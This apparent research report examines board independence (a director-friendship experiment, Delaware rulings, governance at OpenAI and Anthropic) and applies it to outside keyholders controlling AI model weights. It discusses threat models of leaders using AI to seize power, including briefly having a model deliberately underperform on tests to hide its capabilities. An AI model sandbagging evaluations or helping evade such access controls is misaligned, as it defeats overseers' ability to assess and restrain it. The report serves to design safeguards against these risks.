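None of these studies assigned directors to chief executives at random. *Will Disclosure of Friendship Ties Between Directors and CEOs Yield Perverse Effects?* (Rose, Rose and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that came close. The researchers asked 56 experienced directors of US companies to imagine serving on the board of a fictitious company and to decide how far to cut its spending on research and development. A large enough cut would raise the year's earnings and trigger a bonus for the chief executive, possibly at the expense of the company's future.

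One group of directors imagined having no friendship with the chief executive, a second imagined a friendship that stayed private, and a third imagined one that the company disclosed. Accounting Today's *Disclosure of CEO-Director Ties Not Always Beneficial* gives the percentage of each group willing to cut $10 million or more, which was enough for the bonus. The numbers of directors in the table are inferred from those percentages and the total of 56.

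| | Willing to cut $10 million or more | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| No friendship | 6% | 1 of 17 |
| Friendship, not disclosed | 28% | 5 of 18 |
| Friendship, disclosed | 62% | 13 of 21 |

Of the 39 directors who imagined being friends with the chief executive, 18 would have made the large cut, compared with only one of the other 17. A difference that big is unlikely to be chance, and the directors' real histories played no part in it, so the imagined friendship must have caused it.

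Disclosure made the favoritism worse. According to Harvard Business Review's *There Are Risks in Having the CEO's Pals on the Board* (2014), the researchers attribute this to directors feeling morally licensed to act on a friendship once they have admitted to it. They may believe that disclosure has already satisfied their duty to be fair, or that everyone will now allow for the conflict of interest.

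This second result is less certain than the first. If three of the 13 directors in the last row had answered differently, the share would have fallen from 62% to 48%, and the gap between the two groups of friends could easily have been due to chance. The result also conflicts with Balsam and colleagues' suggestion that directors with visible ties hold back on pay because they fear public outrage. A director who had disclosed a friendship at a real company would have to face journalists and angry shareholders, which these directors only had to imagine.

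But outsiders may be less watchful than that argument requires. In a second experiment by Rose and colleagues, M.B.A. students judging the decision as shareholders were more likely to agree with the cut when they knew about the friendship, perhaps because they took the disclosure as a sign of honesty. If real investors react the same way, disclosure removes some of the outside pressure that was supposed to make it work.

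Besides disclosing a friendship, companies can keep the friend off the compensation committee or out of a particular vote, but Rose and colleagues didn't test either measure. Their results are a reason to doubt disclosure on its own, which is tempting because it is often the easiest remedy.

The experiment is strong evidence that friendship can cause leniency, but it provides little evidence about the effect of gratitude for a board seat. Rose and colleagues varied whether the chief executive was the director's friend, but not who had put the director on the board. A stranger recruited by the chief executive might be as lenient as the friends in this experiment, only as lenient as the other directors, or somewhere in between.

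## Case records: court rulings and the boards of AI companies

Judges sometimes have to decide whether a particular director could have refused a particular chief executive. They learn far more about the relationship than any database of shared schools and clubs contains. The disputes they see aren't typical, because shareholders usually sue after something has gone wrong. But judges have to give reasons, so their rulings show which ties count in law.

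### How Delaware judges test independence

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its courts have made much of the law on directors. Independence usually comes up when a shareholder wants to sue an executive on the company's behalf. The board normally decides whether the company sues. To go ahead without the board, the shareholder must give specific facts, at the start of the case and before questioning any witnesses, that raise a reasonable doubt about whether at least half the directors could decide impartially.

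The judge asks whether each director has a personal stake in the outcome and, if not, whether the director is too beholden to someone who does. In *Beam v. Stewart*, Veasey (2004) asks "independent from whom and independent for what purpose?" because the test depends on the decision. The same director can be independent enough to approve a budget but not to decide whether to sue a friend.

Judges give almost no weight to who chose a director. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a director's owing the seat to whoever controls the election isn't enough to show a lack of independence, because most directors get their seats that way. This is reasonable up to a point, since otherwise no director at a company with a controlling shareholder could qualify as independent. But who chose the director is the fact that matters most in the research on co-option.

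### Friends of Martha Stewart and colleagues at Stanford

*Beam v. Stewart* began with Martha Stewart's sale of shares in the drug company ImClone in December 2001. A shareholder in Stewart's own company accused her of selling illegally and wanted to sue her for the harm to the company. Stewart was its chairman and chief executive and controlled 94% of the votes. The board had six members, and nobody disputed that Stewart and the company's president lacked independence, so the shareholder had to cast doubt on only one more director. There were three candidates:

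- Arthur Martinez, whom a longtime friend of Stewart's had recruited to the board. The company's president had called him "an old friend" of Stewart's.
- Darla Moore, who took over that friend's seat. Moore had been at a wedding reception with Stewart, and a magazine had written about their close friendship.
- Naomi Seligman, who had contacted a publisher, allegedly at Stewart's request, to express concern about an unflattering biography of her.

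The trial judge found this evidence insufficient, though he called Moore's case "quite a close call", and the Supreme Court upheld the decision. It said that a relationship must be close enough to produce bias, and that friendship or outside business dealings alone don't meet that standard. *Recent Delaware Supreme Court Decision Clarifies Definition of Independence of Directors* (2005) points out that Stewart's 94% of the votes didn't change the result.

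The trial judge also reasoned that Martinez and Moore would damage their own reputations if they neglected their duties. Jiang and colleagues' finding that prominent Chinese directors dissented more often gives this some support. But the court's view of friendship is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Rose and colleagues, in which even an imagined friendship made many directors more lenient. Suing a friend is a more serious and public decision than the budget cut in that experiment. This could make directors more careful to be fair, or more reluctant to sue.

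A year earlier, another Delaware judge had been much stricter about ties that were arguably less personal. Strine (2003), in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, considered claims that four directors of the software company Oracle had sold shares when they knew its results would disappoint investors. One was Larry Ellison, the chief executive, who sold more than $894 million of shares. Oracle gave a committee of two directors full authority to decide whether to pursue the claims. Both were Stanford professors who had joined the board after the sales. The committee's lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, and its 1,110-page report concluded that Oracle shouldn't sue.

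Strine refused to end the case, citing the accused directors' ties to Stanford. One of the directors was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the committee's members. Another had given nearly $600,000 to parts of the university that the same member was closely affiliated with. Ellison had given Stanford millions, and was considering a $170 million scholarship program around the time the professors joined the board. Strine thought it was too much to ask the professors to consider accusing a colleague and two major donors of insider trading.

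The two accused directors with the closest Stanford ties had also recruited the professors to Oracle's board while a related lawsuit was under way. Strine records this among the facts, but the reasons he gives for doubting the professors' independence are about Stanford. A researcher who studies nominations would probably have started with the recruitment.

Much of the difference between the two rulings comes from the burden of proof. Stewart's opponent had to show that the directors might be biased. Oracle's committee had to show that its own members were independent, after shareholders had been able to gather evidence about them. *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, in an online law casebook from H2O, notes that facts that seem harmless at the first stage can look different at the second. According to Dallum (2009), judges rarely reject such committees' requests to end a case, so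 Oracle is an exception.

Doubt about the committee didn't mean that its conclusion was wrong. The lawsuit continued, and in 2004 the court ruled for the defendants without a trial. In a lawsuit over Oracle's purchase of NetSuite, a company in which Ellison had a large stake, a judge doubted the independence of three outside directors, mainly because of their part in setting Ellison's pay (the law firm Willkie, 2018). Two of them were among the three directors who had approved the deal for Oracle. That case went to trial, and Ellison won in 2023. These rulings are evidence about which directors a judge would trust, but much weaker evidence that the directors a judge doubted made a bad decision.

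### A shared plane and a debt to a family

Two later cases involved closer ties. In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), a shareholder of the games company Zynga accused its founder, Mark Pincus, and other insiders of selling shares ahead of bad news. Pincus held about 61% of the votes. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because it doubted the independence of three outside directors. One co-owned a private plane with her husband and Pincus, which the court took as a sign of an unusually close friendship. The other two were partners in a venture capital firm that had invested in both Zynga and a company Pincus's wife had co-founded.

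Zynga's own board had not classified those two partners as independent under Nasdaq's rules. The court gave this considerable weight because it saw little reason to trust directors whom the company wouldn't call independent. But the court also said that Nasdaq's tests and Delaware's don't always match, so passing Nasdaq's wouldn't have settled the question.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) comes closest to testing whether gratitude compromises a director's independence. The case followed a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell's ice cream that killed three people. A shareholder wanted to sue the chief executive, Paul Kruse, among others, and the result depended on whether one director, W.J. Rankin, was independent of Kruse. Kruse's father had hired Rankin as an administrative assistant, and Rankin rose to finance chief before retiring. The Kruse family had also led a campaign that got a building at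 a local college named after him. If Blue Bell had been listed on a stock exchange, Rankin would have been a gray director.

The lower court had found Rankin independent, partly because he had once voted against Kruse on whether one person should be both chairman and chief executive. The Supreme Court disagreed because it considered that vote very different from deciding to sue someone whose family had given Rankin his career.

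That distinction also matters for the studies of recorded votes. A director may be able to oppose the chief executive on a modest question but not on one with severe consequences for the chief executive, so occasional dissent is only limited evidence of independence. But the Kruse family had given Rankin much more than a board seat. The ruling doesn't show that judges would treat gratitude for a seat alone the same way, and *Aronson* suggests they wouldn't.

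Strine, by then chief justice, wrote the court's opinions in both cases, so one judge wrote all three of the rulings that took social and career ties most seriously. Other justices joined him in the later two, unanimously in *Marchand*, but he left the court in 2019.

### Elon Musk's pay at Tesla

*Tornetta v. Musk* is more informative about individual directors than the earlier cases, because it went to trial and the directors testified. It concerned the pay package that Tesla's board gave Elon Musk in 2018. The package had an initial value of around $56 billion, according to O'Connell (2025) in *Current Month (December 2025)*. In January 2024 the trial judge, Kathaleen McCormick, ruled that Musk controlled Tesla for the purposes of this deal and hadn't shown that the deal was fair to the company.

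McCormick examined the people who were supposed to bargain with Musk. Antonio Gracias was a close friend who had gone on family vacations with Musk. Ira Ehrenpreis, who chaired the compensation committee, had longstanding personal and business ties to Musk. Tesla's general counsel, who often acted as the go-between, had been Musk's divorce lawyer. Robyn Denholm had no such history with Musk, but she had earned most of her wealth as a Tesla director.

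Denholm's case shows that a director can depend heavily on board fees and still count as independent, because the formal tests exclude those fees.

McCormick also found that Musk's dominance created a "distortion field" that kept the board from negotiating at arm's length, according to Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*. Directors who believe nobody could replace Musk can defer to him in this way even without friendship or gratitude.

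Musk eventually kept the pay. Holders of a majority of the disinterested shares approved it again in June 2024, but McCormick wouldn't change her ruling, partly because she found that Tesla had given them misleading information, according to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk’s Tesla Compensation*. On December 19, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court held that canceling the package was the wrong remedy, restored it in full, and awarded $1 in damages to the shareholder who had sued. The justices said they had "varying views" on whether Musk was liable. Bell, Kristy and Grasso complain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission* that the decision left many of the case's questions unanswered. McCormick's findings about Tesla's directors are detailed and based on sworn testimony, but the higher court neither endorsed nor rejected them.

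### Delaware's 2025 law

By then Delaware had changed its law. After McCormick's ruling, Tesla moved its legal home to Texas, and Delaware's politicians worried that other companies would follow. In March 2025 the state enacted Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which protects many deals between a company and its executives or controlling shareholder from legal challenge if disinterested directors have approved them.

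SB 21 also makes it easier for directors of listed companies to count as disinterested. If the board determines that a director meets the exchange's independence tests, judges must presume that the director is disinterested in any deal to which he or she isn't a party. When the deal involves a controlling shareholder, the board must also apply those tests to the director's relationship with that shareholder. To overcome the presumption, a challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" that show a material interest in the deal or a material relationship with someone who has one. Nomination by an interested person is not, by itself, evidence against a director. This provision puts the principle from *Aronson* into statute.

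The case for SB 21 is mostly about predictability. Executives can plan a deal more easily if they know in advance whose approval will protect it. Lawyers for Clearway Energy, the company at the center of the challenge to the law, also argued that it only sets out how judges should decide shareholders' claims and doesn't abolish them, according to Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Upholds Elon Musk-Led Overhaul of State’s Business Law* (2026).

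But the law gives extra weight to tests that predict monitoring poorly. In Hwang and Kim's study, for example, social ties mattered for pay and formal independence alone did not. Sharing a plane might still be enough to overcome the presumption of independence. A friendship like Darla Moore's with Martha Stewart was not enough in 2004 and is even less likely to be enough now.

The challenge came from Thomas Drew Rutledge, a Clearway shareholder who had sued over a $117 million purchase from the company's controlling shareholder. According to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*, Rutledge argued that the law unlawfully limited the powers of Delaware's business court and wiped out claims that shareholders already had. The law also covers past deals, unless someone had sued over them by February 17, 2025. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments and upheld the law on February 27, 2026, as Reed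 Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21* reports. Judges still have to work out how much evidence it takes to overcome the presumption.

### OpenAI's board in 2023

Almost all of these lawsuits concern directors who went along with the chief executive. OpenAI's directors instead dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose sitting directors chose new ones. Altman was on the board from the beginning and became chief executive in 2019. By November 2023 the board had six members. The three insiders were Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and the policy researcher Helen Toner.

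OpenAI wasn't a listed company, so it never had to disclose who had proposed D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as directors. D'Angelo and McCauley joined in 2018 and Toner in 2021, so only Toner joined after Altman became chief executive and counts as co-opted. But Altman was already a director when all three arrived, and presumably had some say in each appointment. Toner had also worked for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had received a board seat when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and she joined the board in the year its representative left.

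On November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Their four votes were a majority because three other directors had left earlier in the year and the board hadn't replaced them. On a board of nine, the four would have lost if everyone else had supported Altman.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Sutskever signed the letter too. Altman was back four days after the dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. Altman got a board seat only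 after outside lawyers had reviewed what happened.

The two sides still disagree about the reasons. The review found that trust had broken down between Altman and the board, and that concerns about AI safety hadn't prompted the decision. In a 2024 interview, Toner said the directors had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund. These accounts can be reconciled, because a board that can't rely on what the chief executive tells it can't oversee safety either, even if no particular product alarmed it.

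All three outside directors at OpenAI voted to dismiss Altman, the chief executive, who had been on the board when they joined. Their vote disproves any claim that overseers never refuse, though one case can't show how often they do. These directors may have been unusual, since they held no equity in OpenAI and at least one had ties to an outside funder. D'Angelo and McCauley also joined before Altman became chief executive, which fits the finding that directors who joined before the chief executive took office are tougher.

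The episode also shows that overseers can oppose a chief executive and still lose. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court overruled them. They lost because the employees and the main investor could leave and take most of the company's value with them. Any later director considering a similar vote knows that this one failed. Toner and McCauley concluded in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives.

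### Who chooses OpenAI's overseers now

In March 2024, after the review, Altman rejoined the board along with three new outside directors. Two months later OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee with Altman as a member. He left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who had joined the board in August, became its chair.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove all its directors. An agreement with California's attorney general gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds.

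But the foundation's directors, who included Altman at the time of the restructuring, still choose their own successors. Many of them also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the agreement offers stronger protection than earlier proposals, but worries that with so many shared directors, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

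OpenAI has partly addressed this. Kolter and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined in September 2026, sit only on the foundation's board, though Christiano attends the business's board meetings as an observer without a vote. This gives them some distance from the business. But Christiano used to lead safety research at OpenAI and was later one of the first overseers of its rival Anthropic. Few people have the right expertise, and most of them already know each other, so a rule against all prior ties would exclude many of the best candidates.

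After an internal group has assessed a model, Altman or someone he designates also makes the initial decision on whether it is safe enough to release. The committee then has to step in to stop a release, which is harder than withholding approval. Directors who want to avoid a confrontation can let the release go ahead by doing nothing.

### Who chooses Anthropic's trustees

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and tried to create overseers who didn't answer to investors. The five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust hold a special class of stock that lets them elect some of the company's directors. They personally own no equity in Anthropic, which pays them only for their time.

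Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Since then, trustees have elected their own successors for one-year terms. But they must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new appointments and consider their views, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside advisers.

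Candidates seem to meet management before they join. When Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, became a trustee, Anthropic's announcement quoted him on his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and president, and with the trust's team. It would be strange if they hadn't met, but consultation gives the founders a chance to object to anyone they find threatening, and outsiders can't tell whether they have ever done so.

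Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains from the first five trustees. The former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Fontaine joined later. The fifth seat has been vacant since August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

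Cuéllar's move shows why a ban on equity isn't enough. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced his work as a trustee. But other trustees now know that the company they oversee may offer them a senior position, the kind of reward that Lin found at companies with controlling shareholders. Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for several years after they leave the trust would remove most of this incentive.

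The trust's main power is over board seats, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 changed who fills the seats that the trust does not. The table combines the seats that *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed in early October with the rules in Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Seats | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now |
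|---|---|---|
| 4 | The trust | The trust |
| 2 (Dario and Daniela Amodei) | Holders of common stock | Shareholders, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders' company |
| 1 | Holders of preferred stock, mostly investors | Shareholders, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders' company |

The seven co-founders jointly own the company that holds the 50.1%, and it keeps that share however much stock Anthropic issues. If they can't reach a majority on how to vote, their votes follow those of the public shareholders. The arrangement ends once it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Until then, outside investors can no longer fill the one board seat they used to, and only the trust can appoint a director against the founders' wishes.

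The trust's four of seven seats on Anthropic's board are a majority only if it fills all four. Trust-appointed directors first became a majority in April 2026, but one resigned in May. As loops points out, this left three directors on each side in early October, with the chief executive able to break a tie. The vacancy helped Anthropic's chief executive, whereas earlier vacancies at OpenAI had helped the directors who opposed its chief executive.

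Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used that exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Guo and Masulis's results suggest that keeping management off such committees makes boards stricter. The effect should be smaller at Anthropic, since the committee doesn't elect the trust's four directors, but the appointment is still a change for the worse.

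Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent check on how it develops AI, and as an experiment that it may need to correct. For that reason, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Critics focus on this provision. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic would have little reason to keep the trust agreement, or even the size of the supermajority, private unless the terms were weak. Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

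Accounts of what the trust can do also differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes it as able to stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They get advance notice of some major actions, which loops says include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. If they object, they have to act through the directors they elect and replace any who won't listen, which could take longer than the transfer.

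Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for this is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The outcome also depends on everyone else at the company. Like OpenAI's directors, the trust's directors would have a clear legal right to dismiss their chief executive, Dario Amodei, but Anthropic's employees and investors could respond as OpenAI's did.

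## What the evidence implies for keyholders appointed by an AI company's leaders

OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's trustees can restrain a chief executive mainly by changing who runs the company. Keyholders would have a narrower power to control what anyone, including the chief executive, can do with the model weights. The case for keyholders starts from the possibility of a company's leaders using its AI to seize power.

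### How leaders could end up with exclusive access

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute for AI strategy. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts at skills such as weapons development, hacking and political strategy. The danger is that only a few people have such AI, because people could keep each other in check if everyone had it.

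They expect access to narrow in roughly this way:

1. Costs rise and AI speeds up AI research, so only a few companies stay at the frontier.
2. Those companies withhold their most dangerous capabilities from the public, and later from many of their own employees, for good safety reasons.
3. The chief executive demands unrestricted and unmonitored access, perhaps to be more productive or to reduce legal liability, and employees find it hard to refuse.
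4. AI takes over the research, so few employees need access at all.

The leaders could then hide how capable their models are, for example by instructing a model to do badly on tests.

AI companies already keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual safeguards against harmful requests. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that Anthropic had such versions of Claude Mythos Preview during training and used one in a virology trial. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), warns that a company could accumulate power undetected through AI that it uses only internally, and it recommends tiered access and a board to oversee internal use.

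Nobody can say how likely a seizure of power is. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson put the risk for the United States at about 10% but called the number "very made up". His estimate also includes coups by a head of state, which keyholders at a company might do little to stop. Board research has some bearing only on the third step, because that step depends on whether people will refuse a leader who has power over them.

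### What outside keyholders would add

RAND, a research organization, advises AI companies to encrypt their weights and let only authorized staff use them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes security measures, drawn largely from Anthropic's risk reports, that include approval by several people for the most sensitive assets. But Anthropic claims in those reports to protect only against unsophisticated insiders and attackers without state backing. A chief executive can give orders to the most sophisticated insiders in the company. If the people who approve access are employees, they are in much the same position as inside directors.

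Davidson and colleagues want security that holds up against senior executives, and suggest requiring several people's permission to use models without guardrails. One way to do this would be to have outside keyholders, who don't work for the chief executive, approve that use. They would also cover a gap in existing oversight. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a model's release, but leaders who want exclusive access don't need to release the model.

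In the simplest threshold scheme, any three of five keyholders can combine their shares to rebuild the key to the encrypted weights. But someone who rebuilds the key on an ordinary computer can copy the weights and use them again without approval. To control each use, the hardware has to check for approval. Sastry and colleagues suggest in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI chips could start work only when all the required parties have cryptographically signed the request. They compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes another option, in which each party holds a different part of the model, so nobody can run it alone.

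The technology for shared cryptographic control is immature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no prototype for training runs and rated the idea speculative. The nearest practical precedent is a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body. Each side could approve or deny the computations in a safety evaluation, while Anthropic kept its weights private and the institute its test questions (*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, 2025). The trial is good evidence that an outsider can hold a working veto, but it covered only an evaluation that both sides wanted.

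Even a scheme that perfectly controls access to model weights protects only the models it covers. Davidson and colleagues note that technical staff often fine-tune models (train them further), which can remove the safeguards. A leader could also train a new model outside the scheme. Keyholders would therefore need some say over training as well as access.

Most proposals for shared control give the keys to institutions. Sastry and colleagues mention regulators, independent auditors and an international body. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests a national regulator, a treaty organization or a consortium of safety evaluators. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the founding countries of a joint AI project each hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the countries (six of the suggested nine) must agree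 before anyone can decrypt the weights.

Nobody seems to have published a method for choosing individual outside keyholders at an AI company. Ansari lists how to select signatories as an open question. No study has tested such keyholders, so any conclusion about how they would behave is an inference from company boards.

### How the job differs from a director's

Boards oversee a company continuously, and much of the leniency researchers have found in them is inaction, such as not dismissing a poorly performing chief executive. A keyholder who does nothing blocks access to the weights. Loyalty should therefore matter less than it does on a board, because the leader needs the keyholder to actively approve access.

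But this advantage depends on requests being rare. If keyholders approve 50 routine requests a week, they get into the habit of saying yes, and refusing becomes confrontational. Even keyholders with no loyalty to the leader could fall into this habit, as the Israeli directors appointed by government ministers seem to have done.

Directors also decide as a group, so a well-prepared director can change colleagues' minds. Keyholders might decide separately. If any three of five keyholders could approve a request, a leader with three loyal ones would then never have to answer the other two's objections, and those two might not even hear about the request. In this respect, loyalty should matter more among keyholders than among directors. But keyholders who rarely meet can't shun each other for causing trouble, as directors do in Westphal and Khanna's research. Sending every request to all five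 and letting them discuss it would give objectors a chance to persuade the others, but it would also bring back some of the social pressure.

A keyholder's loyalty to the leader probably matters more when refusals are secret. Chinese directors' dissenting votes mattered mainly because their companies had to disclose them. A keyholder's refusal might stay confidential because the request involves dangerous capabilities. The leader could then replace the keyholder without having to explain why in public.

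Secrecy also weakens the effect of reputation. If nobody outside the company learns how keyholders decide, they have little reputation to gain by refusing or lose by approving. Jiang and colleagues found that directors with more press coverage dissented more often, but this is weaker evidence that an eminent scientist or retired judge would be a safe choice when the decisions are secret. One solution is to hide each keyholder's decision from the company's leaders and show it to a regulator. The leaders wouldn't know whom to punish, and the keyholder would still have to answer to the regulator.

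Directors have legal duties to the company, and shareholders can sue them, though the Delaware cases show how hard that can be. A keyholder's duties would depend on a contract or a new law. If the contract is with the company, its leaders may decide whether to enforce it, and they are unlikely to sue a keyholder for approving a request they made themselves. Loyalty to the leaders should therefore influence keyholders more than it influences directors, unless someone outside the company can enforce the duty to refuse.

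Independence is worth less when keyholders rely on the company for information, because a convincing false description would fool independent and loyal keyholders alike. Duchin and colleagues found something similar on boards, where adding outside directors helped only if those directors could easily learn about the company. Directors at least have audited accounts and a share price, while keyholders might have only the leader's description of what the model will do. Brundage and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders lack reliable ways to check AI developers' claims about safety and security.

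Keyholders' independence would be more valuable if they had better information. Protected hardware can give evidence of which program it is running, so keyholders could approve a particular program instead of a description of one. That would work well for a fixed evaluation, but much less well for an open-ended session in which a chief executive asks a model for advice, because nobody can inspect the questions in advance.

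Keyholders might also face much higher stakes than directors do. Few people who would approve a friend's pay rise would knowingly help that friend overthrow a government, so the findings on pay could exaggerate the problem. But a leader planning a coup would be unlikely to reveal it. The leader might present the request as urgent security research, and a keyholder who trusted the leader only slightly too much could approve it.

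### How many loyal keyholders it takes

Suppose three of five keyholders must approve each request, and the leader makes an improper one. Each independent keyholder approves it by mistake with probability 0.1, while loyal ones always approve it. With L loyal keyholders, the request passes if at least 3 − L of the other 5 − L approve it by mistake.

With one loyal keyholder, for example, the request passes only if at least two of the other four make a mistake. The chance that none does is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, and the chance that exactly one does is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.2916. The chance that the request passes is therefore 1 − 0.6561 − 0.2916 = 0.0523, or 5.2%.

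This assumes that keyholders make their mistakes separately. In practice they would read the same briefing, and might share the same training and friends. The table adds two cases with correlated judgment. In the last column, the independent keyholders always reach the same verdict, which is wrong 10% of the time. In the middle column, they share a verdict in this way on half of all requests and judge the rest separately.

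| Loyal keyholders | Separate judgments | Shared judgment half the time | Always a shared judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 5.4% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.2% | 7.6% | 10% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 18.6% | 10% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If no keyholders are loyal to the leader, correlated mistakes make an improper approval up to 12 times as likely, because one bad briefing can mislead all five keyholders, who are then no better than one. If two are loyal, correlation makes an improper approval less likely, because the leader needs only one of the other three to make a mistake, and that is more likely when they judge separately. But the leader often writes the briefing, so the real chance of a shared mistake could be well above 10%.

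A leader who is refused can also ask again. If keyholders judge each request afresh, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 2.5% when no keyholder is loyal to the leader, and 61% when two are. A refusal should therefore stay on the record and make the next attempt harder.

The assumption that loyal keyholders always approve is probably too pessimistic, because the board studies found leniency rather than obedience. In the experiment by Rose and colleagues, fewer than half of the directors who imagined a friendship with the chief executive made the research cut that favored the executive. If loyal keyholders approve half the time and everyone judges separately, an improper request has a 2.8% chance of passing with one loyal keyholder, 8.2% with two and 20% with three. These figures are only illustrative, since a research budget is a poor stand-in for a request that could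 help someone seize power. But they suggest that a group with some loyal keyholders could still refuse many improper requests.

Replacing keyholders gradually changes how many are loyal to the leader. Suppose all five start out independent, and the leader replaces the longest-serving one each year. The table shows the chance that an improper request passes if every new keyholder is loyal, and the chance if each is only 50% likely to be loyal because the leader can't reliably tell who will be. In both cases, loyal keyholders always approve the request, and the others each judge it separately.

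| Years of replacements | Every new keyholder is loyal | Each has an even chance of being loyal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 100% | 24.7% |
| 4 | 100% | 42.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 59.3% |

So a scheme can start out strong and be useless three years later, even if the leader has broken no rule and planned nothing. A leader who fills each vacancy with a trusted acquaintance for innocent reasons could have three loyal keyholders by the time a chance to seize power arises. Davidson and colleagues argue that many leaders would seize power only if they got an easy opportunity, so an accidental majority of friends is a real risk.

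Requiring four approvals instead of three would make improper requests less likely to pass. If keyholders judge separately, an improper request would have a 2.8% chance of passing with two loyal keyholders and a 19% chance with three. But the higher threshold would also block more legitimate work. If independent keyholders also wrongly refuse a proper request 10% of the time, five of them would block 0.9% of proper requests when three approvals are enough and 8.1% when four are needed. Leaders who find keyholders obstructive will have an excuse to abolish them, so a higher threshold suits rare and dangerous uses better than daily work.

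### The case for giving leaders a say

Leaders have some good arguments for taking part in the selection. They know the field, and few people understand both frontier AI and security well enough to judge a difficult request. Cai and colleagues found that boards' connections helped them recruit people with skills they lacked. Leaders also have to trust keyholders with secrets. A careless keyholder could leak information about dangerous capabilities, and a hostile one could delay a legitimate project. Unless a law requires keyholders, a company may refuse to adopt the scheme if it has no influence over who is chosen.

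A leader might also tell friendly keyholders more than strangers, as in Adams and Ferreira's model of boards. But keyholders don't have to give advice, and if they refuse every request they don't understand, a leader who explains too little won't get their approval. The company could also set out in advance what each request must contain. Sastry and colleagues say that people with a vote or veto over a training run must know its relevant features, and a rule can require the company to disclose those features whether or not the keyholders are the leader's friends.

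Leaders can also contribute what they know without choosing the keyholders. They could suggest candidates to an outside body and object to others on specific grounds, such as a security risk or a job at a competitor. The outside body would decide whether each objection is valid and keep a record of it. An unlimited right to object would give leaders almost as much control as the right to choose, because they could reject people until someone agreeable came up.

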